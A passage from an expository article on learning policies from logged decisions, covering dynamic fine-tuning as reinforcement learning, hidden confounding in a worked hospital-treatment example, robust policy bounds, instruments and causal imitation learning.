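where the average is over answers y that the model itself would generate, and 1[y = y*] is 1 if y matches the example and 0 otherwise. This has the form of a reinforcement learning update with a reward of 1/π for an exact match. The less likely the model thinks the example is, the larger the reward, which they argue makes training unstable and encourages memorisation. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies by π to cancel this factor, and applies the correction separately to each token.

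Since π∇ ln π = ∇π, DFT maximises the average probability of the logged actions instead of their average log-probability. For mild patients in the log, that average is 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p), where p is the probability of treatment, and it is highest at p = 0. DFT would learn to treat all severe patients and no mild ones. Although it is derived from reinforcement learning, it uses no outcomes and amounts to picking the most frequent action. It should work well when the most common choice in the data is right and the model already gives it a reasonable probability, but badly when the model has to learn something new, because a token with probability 0.001 gets a thousandth of its usual weight.

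The published results largely fit this account. The table gives percentage scores from three papers, including *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tested three models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions outside the training domain.

| Test | Source | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Wu and colleagues | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
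| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | Wu and colleagues | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| Factual questions | Wu and colleagues | 31.2 | 36.6 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 10,000 examples | Zhu and colleagues | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 |
| Medicine, 100,000 examples | Zhu and colleagues | 31.4 | 35.7 | 38.1 |
| GPQA, first model | *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* | 25.9 | 31.7 | 27.7 |
| GPQA, second model | *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* | 33.9 | 32.8 | 30.4 |
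| GPQA, third model | *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* | 27.0 | 30.6 | 26.6 |

Importance weighting was also inconsistent on GPQA. It scored 37.7 for the first model, well above plain fine-tuning, but 32.4 and 27.0 for the other two.

Wu and colleagues also used DFT on filtered successes. They sampled four answers to each of 100,000 mathematics questions from a small model and kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Plain fine-tuning on these answers gave an average score of 24.0, and DFT gave 35.4. DFT learned from a fixed log, yet it outscored GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates new answers during training, which reached 32.0. However, this result comes from one small model. The tests also sampled answers at random from the model's full distribution, which favours any method that concentrates probability on likely tokens. Testing each trained model on its most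 probable answer would show how much of the advantage remains.

Zhu and colleagues found that DFT can move a model far from its original state as training concentrates on examples to which the model already assigns high probability. They added a penalty for this drift, much like the penalties for departing from an observed policy. On the medical questions, the penalty raised DFT's score from 29.2 to 42.0 with 10,000 examples and from 38.1 to 40.0 with 100,000. It helped less on mathematics, where it slightly lowered the average score with 30,000 examples.

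*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) also treats fine-tuning as reinforcement learning, but its weights are nearly the opposite of DFT's, which favor what the model already finds likely. It argues that plain fine-tuning spends as much effort on examples the model has mastered as on those it can't solve. The method therefore subtracts the model's current probability of success from the reward of 1, so an example with a 90% chance of success gets a weight of 0.1 and one with a 10% chance gets 0.9. The analogy with reinforcement learning supports both methods, so developers have to choose between them by testing whether their model mainly needs to use existing skills more reliably or to learn new ones.

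## What happens when the log omits what the agent knew

Doctors act on many things they never write down, such as how a patient looks or how well the patient coped with an earlier treatment. An unrecorded factor that affects both the choice of action and the outcome is a hidden confounder, and it violates unconfoundedness. Every treatment effect calculated from the patient log so far depends on the assumption that no such factor exists.

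Suppose instead that half of the 500 severe patients carry a marker that the doctors can see but don't record. The doctors treat all 250 marked patients, and 68% of them recover. They treat 150 of the 250 unmarked patients, and 20% of the unmarked group recover. Treatment doesn't change the recovery rate in either group.

| Severe patients | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
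|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 250 | 170 | 0 | – |
| Unmarked | 150 | 30 | 100 | 20 |
| Total, as in the log | 400 | 200 | 100 | 20 |

The last row is identical to the original log, so treatment still appears to raise recovery by 0.30, but its true effect is now zero. Treated patients recovered more often because 250 of the 400 were marked, while none of the untreated patients were.

### What each method would report

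An analyst looking for the best policy would still recommend treating every severe patient and expect 50% of them to recover, but only 44% would, the same share as under the doctors. Treating only severe cases has a value of 0.57 instead of 0.60, and its gain over the doctors' 0.56 comes entirely from leaving mild patients untreated. More data would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong figure. Doubly robust estimation doesn't help, because the propensities and the outcome model both leave out the marker. Ordinary pessimism doesn't help either, because its confidence bounds cover only sampling error.

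Imitation still correctly estimates how often the doctors treat severe patients. A policy copied from the log that treats a random 80% of them would also match the doctors' 44% recovery rate, but only because the treatment has no effect.

Inverse reinforcement learning still gives a reward of +1.39 for treating a severe patient, but this figure now combines two kinds of decision. The log-odds of treatment are 0.41 for unmarked patients. The doctors treat every marked patient, which no finite reward can explain. Counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning adds a second error by attributing the doctors' choices to a 30-point benefit that doesn't exist.

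Under the earlier choice rule, inverse online learning would still infer a perceived effect of +0.20 in severe cases. It could also interpret a change in the patient mix as a change in the doctors' beliefs. If the share of marked patients rose from 40% to 60%, the treatment rate would rise from 76% to 84% under the same policy. The inferred perceived effect would then rise from 0.17 to 0.24, even though the doctors' view of the drug had not changed.

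### Limits on hidden confounding

Without assumptions about what is missing, we can infer very little about the treatment's effect from the log. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, between 40% and 60% would have recovered, depending on how the 100 patients they left untreated would have responded. If they had treated nobody, between 4% and 84% would have recovered. The effect therefore lies between −0.44 and +0.56.

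Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, narrow this range by limiting how strongly hidden factors can influence the agent's choices. They let the true propensity depend on the patient's potential outcome, and assume that the true odds of an action differ from the odds estimated from the log by at most a factor Γ. At Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. If W is the usual weight, one divided by the estimated propensity, the true weight must lie between

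1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1).

For treated severe patients, W is 1.25, so at Γ = 2 the true weight is between 1.125 and 1.5. For untreated ones, W is 5 and the true weight is between 3 and 9. The worst case for the treatment gives low weights to treated patients who recovered and high weights to those who didn't, and does the reverse for untreated patients. The recovery rate is then 1.125/(1.125 + 1.5) = 43% with treatment and (20 × 9)/(20 × 9 + 80 × 3) = 43% without it. Confounding of this strength could therefore account for the whole apparent effect.

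This calculation is slightly too cautious. The treated patients represent all 500 severe patients, so their weights should add up to 500, but the worst-case weights add up to 525. Kallus and Zhou rescale the weights to correct the total, which pushes some of them outside the permitted range. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the sharp bound, the tightest one the assumption allows, and gives an estimator with the lowest possible variance among unbiased estimators. The table gives the lowest possible effect in severe cases under each method.

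| Γ | Kallus and Zhou | Sharp bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| 1.5 | +0.14 | +0.19 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.09 |
| 2.5 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.09 |

The doctors treated 200 of the 220 severe patients who were going to recover, odds of 10 to 1. The odds for severe patients overall were 4 to 1, so the confounding in this example has a strength of Γ = 10/4 = 2.5. The sharp bound reaches the true effect of zero at exactly that value.

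Kallus and Zhou choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret relative to a baseline, usually current practice. If the baseline is in the policy class and Γ is large enough, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as 1/√n. If the baseline is to treat no one, their method would treat severe patients when Γ is below 2 and leave them untreated when it is above 2. If the baseline is to treat everyone, the method would treat severe patients in both cases, because the log doesn't rule out a benefit.

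The best policy also depends on the criterion. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) develops estimators for both the worst-case value of a policy and its worst-case improvement over a baseline. At Γ = 3, the sharp bounds guarantee that at least 43% of severe patients would recover if all were treated, and at least 9% if none were. Maximising the worst-case value therefore means treating everyone, while an analyst who requires a guaranteed improvement over no treatment would treat nobody. The guarantee for treatment is stronger mainly because the log contains four times as many treated patients as untreated ones.

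Γ has to come from outside the log. One way to judge a plausible value is to hide a recorded variable and see how much the odds of treatment change. In the patient log, the odds are 1 to 1 when severity is hidden and 4 to 1 for severe patients. A hidden factor that influenced treatment as much as severity does would therefore mean Γ = 4, far more than is needed to explain away the effect.

Kallus and Zhou's main case study is hormone replacement therapy. Observational data from the Women's Health Initiative suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but a parallel randomised trial stopped its treatment arm early because heart disease had risen dangerously. One explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise more and eat better. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and tested them on 13,594 from the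 trial. The results show how the methods perform under realistic confounding, but they can't guide decisions about who should take hormones because the outcome was blood pressure with an artificial bonus for treatment. Policies trained without accounting for confounding did harm, while the robust policies improved on treating nobody across a range of bonuses.

### Instruments and randomised data

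Instead of assuming a limit on confounding, an analyst can sometimes use an instrument, which is something that changes the agent's action but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose a rota randomly assigns each severe patient to one of two doctors. Both doctors treat every marked patient, but the first treats 80% of unmarked patients and the second treats 40%. The first therefore treats 90% of severe patients and the second 70%, yet 44% of each doctor's severe patients recover. The estimated effect of treatment is the difference in recovery rates divided by the difference in treatment rates, (0.44 − 0.44)/(0.90 − 0.70) = 0.

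This estimate applies only to patients whose treatment depended on which doctor they saw, all of whom are unmarked. If the drug saved the lives of marked patients, the estimate would still be zero, and a hospital that withdrew the drug on that basis would do serious harm. The instrument would also fail if the first doctor gave better care in other ways.

Randomising treatment itself avoids both problems, because it shows what happens to marked patients who are not treated. In a trial of 200 severe patients, half of them treated, the standard error of the effect would be 0.07. That is small enough to distinguish an effect of zero from one of 0.30, which no log could do here, however large.

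### When matching the agent's actions isn't enough

The copied policy does worse than the doctors if only 20% of marked patients would recover without treatment, instead of the 68% in the example. The log stays the same, because the doctors treat every marked patient. Like the doctors, the copy treats 80% of severe patients, but it picks them at random instead of by need. It therefore leaves a fifth of the marked patients untreated, and the recovery rate falls from 44% to 39%.

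*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a more extreme example. A drone films cars on a highway from above and records their positions and speeds, but not the tail lights that drivers respond to. In the paper's simplified version, the right action depends on a tail light that is on half the time, regardless of what the drone records. The driver always acts correctly and earns a reward of 1. A perfect clone of the recorded behaviour chooses each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average.

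They also give a condition under which imitation is safe, called the π-backdoor criterion. The analyst draws a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and then removes the arrows leaving the action. A set of recorded variables meets the criterion if conditioning on it blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome. A clone that uses only such a set matches the expert's distribution of outcomes. If no such set exists, the diagram alone cannot guarantee that any policy will match it. In the patient log, the path from treatment back to the marker and on to recovery stays open, so no set qualifies. The clone did no harm in the original example only because the treatment happened to have no effect.

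Adding recorded variables can make imitation worse. In one of Zhang and colleagues' highway tests, the log included the braking of a car in the next lane. That car's driver responded to the same tail light as the expert, and also to the weather, which affected the reward too. If a clone uses the neighbour's braking to guess at the tail light, its actions become linked to the weather in a way that the expert's were not. A clone that ignored the neighbour's braking almost exactly reproduced the expert's distribution of rewards, with a total difference in probability of 0.002, compared with 0.294 for the clone that used every recorded variable.

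When no set qualifies but the action affects the outcome only through some recorded variable, the learner may still be able to use the data to find a policy that reproduces the expert's distribution of that variable. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that searches for such cases.

### Clones that copy a symptom of the action

A clone can also fail when its logged inputs include an effect of the action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. Suppose the driver brakes in long stretches, so that 98% of frames have the same action as the one before. Copying the light would then predict 98% of the logged actions, but a car that waits for the light before braking will never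 start to brake. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from other cues, such as a pedestrian in the road.

De Haan and colleagues tested this in two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games by training clones with and without the previous action as an input. Both versions predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When the clones were in control, those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, they scored lower despite having a lower prediction error.

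The same pattern appears in driving results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from Dequan Wang and colleagues. Two clones learned to drive in a realistic video game, but only one received the car's recent path as input.

| Measure | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
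| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The collision counts vary too much to be conclusive on their own, but the difference in distance is large. An analyst who chose the clone with the lower error on held-out data would pick the worse driver.

De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by experiment. The learner either tries out different subsets and records its total reward, or asks the expert about situations in which the subsets disagree. Trying them out took tens of episodes in MountainCar and Hopper. Asking the expert worked there too, but not in the Atari games. Both approaches need more than a finished log. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs only the ability to choose the system's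 starting state. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that works entirely offline, but it must assume in advance that the previous action is the misleading input.

### Causal imitation over long tasks

Early causal methods worked only on short, simple tasks. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, extend them to mazes that take a simulated robot hundreds or thousands of steps to cross. In the ant mazes, a hidden wind pushes a four-legged robot and disturbs its compass. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only the compass. In the humanoid mazes, hidden tremors replace the wind.

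The causal methods choose their inputs with the π-backdoor criterion, which excludes the compass. Checking the criterion over a thousand steps would be impractical, so Tagor and colleagues check it over a short window and reuse the result at every step. This is valid if hidden influences last no longer than the window and the causal structure never changes. They then apply existing imitation algorithms, such as IQ-Learn and SQIL, to the remaining inputs. SQIL gives a reward of 1 to the expert's steps and 0 to the learner's own. The table shows how often each method reached the goal, in per cent.

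| Maze | Expert | Plain cloning | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

The two new methods succeeded about 90% as often as the expert, averaged over the four mazes. The ant mazes give the clearest evidence, since all four non-causal methods that Tagor and colleagues tried scored zero there. In the large humanoid maze, the expert rarely succeeded, and the difference between plain and causal cloning was within the noise.

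The non-causal methods failed because the wind changed between training and testing. When the wind stayed the same, they earned about as much reward as the causal methods, and sometimes more, because the compass was a useful clue. Testing a clone under the conditions that produced the log would therefore not have revealed the problem. But the causal methods require the analyst to know the causal diagram, and both new algorithms need to practise in the environment, so they could not learn from a hospital's finished log alone.

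*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, distinguishes between privileged information, which only the expert can see, and confounding noise, which neither the expert nor the imitator can see. The marker is privileged information, which a good imitator should try to recover. The imitator should learn to ignore noise that disturbs both the recorded states and the expert's actions. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) handle both kinds of hidden factor by using earlier parts of each episode as instruments, because these help predict the current state but should be unrelated to fresh noise. Their method did better than earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks, and they prove a bound on how far the imitator can fall short of the expert.

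If noise persists, the recent past is no longer a valid instrument. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) allows for noise that affects actions over several steps. The method first tests whether a candidate instrument is valid, then learns a policy either offline or with a simulator.

### Preferences over estimated outcomes

An incomplete log can mislead counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning in two ways, because the method uses both the agent's choices and the analyst's estimates of what each action would do. Bica and colleagues make these estimates with a model trained on patients' histories, assuming there are no hidden confounders. They then fit the reward weights with a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm, using the estimated outcomes as features.

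In simulated cancer treatment, the true reward weights were −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects. Over ten runs, the method recovered them more accurately than the alternatives did, and a version that ignored patients' histories failed to recover them at all. Bica and colleagues also studied 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. Body temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count, which agrees with medical guidelines. The learned policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 77.5% for the next best method.

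The simulation had no hidden confounder, and the simulated expert had learned to maximise the true reward, so it tested how well the method works when its assumptions hold. The intensive-care result is plausible, but doctors who followed a guideline about fever would produce it too, whatever they believed about the effects of antibiotics.

Bica and colleagues partly anticipate Chan and colleagues' objection that doctors may misperceive the true effects. They claim only that doctors behave as if they calculated these effects, not that they actually do. This is a fair defence of the model as a summary of behaviour, but it doesn't make the weights a reliable guide to what doctors want. Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points and the chance of side effects by 10, but a doctor believes the second figure is 20. If the doctor is indifferent about prescribing the drug,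 side effects must matter 1.5 times as much to the doctor as recovery. An analyst who uses the true figures will mistake the doctor's false belief for a stronger preference, and conclude that side effects matter three times as much as recovery.

Hidden confounding has a similar result even if the doctor is right about everything, because the analyst gets the treatment's effects wrong and the inferred weights compensate for the error. In the marker example, the analyst thinks the doctors are pursuing a 30-point gain in recovery. The true effect is zero, and with that effect no weight on recovery could explain why they treat 80% of severe patients.

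### Mistaken doctors and incomplete logs

Chan and colleagues avoid equating true and perceived effects, but inverse online learning still assumes that the log contains everything the agent knew. Without this assumption, a mistaken doctor and a well-informed doctor whose log is incomplete can look the same. The table gives four accounts of the severe patients. All four reproduce the log, and in each, 44% of patients recover under the doctors' own decisions.

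| Account | Nobody treated | Everybody treated | A random 80% treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marker, and the treatment works | 20% | 50% | 44% |
| The treatment works only for marked patients | 20% | 44% | 39% |
| The treatment does nothing | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| The treatment harms marked patients, 90% of whom would recover without it | 55% | 44% | 46% |

If the first account is true, the log is complete and the doctors are making a mistake by leaving 100 patients untreated. Under the second, the doctors treat everyone who can benefit, so those 100 patients lose nothing. Under the third, the doctors give 400 patients a useless drug. Under the fourth, the drug lowers recovery by 11 points, although it appears to raise it by 30.

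No analysis of severity, treatment and recovery can separate these accounts, because all three columns are the same in each. Replacing the doctors' judgement with random choices would separate some of the accounts. If a copy that treats a random 80% does worse than the doctors, they must have been using helpful information missing from the log. If it does better, their choices were making things worse. If it does equally well, the first and third accounts remain possible, and the hospital would have to test withholding the drug to decide between them.

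Asking the doctors why they treated some patients and not others could reveal the marker, and recording it would show that treatment makes no difference to unmarked patients. But the doctors have never left a marked patient untreated, so overlap fails for that group, and even a complete log would not show what the drug does for them. The doctors haven't seen untreated marked patients either, so they may be wrong about this group for their whole careers without seeing a case that contradicts them.
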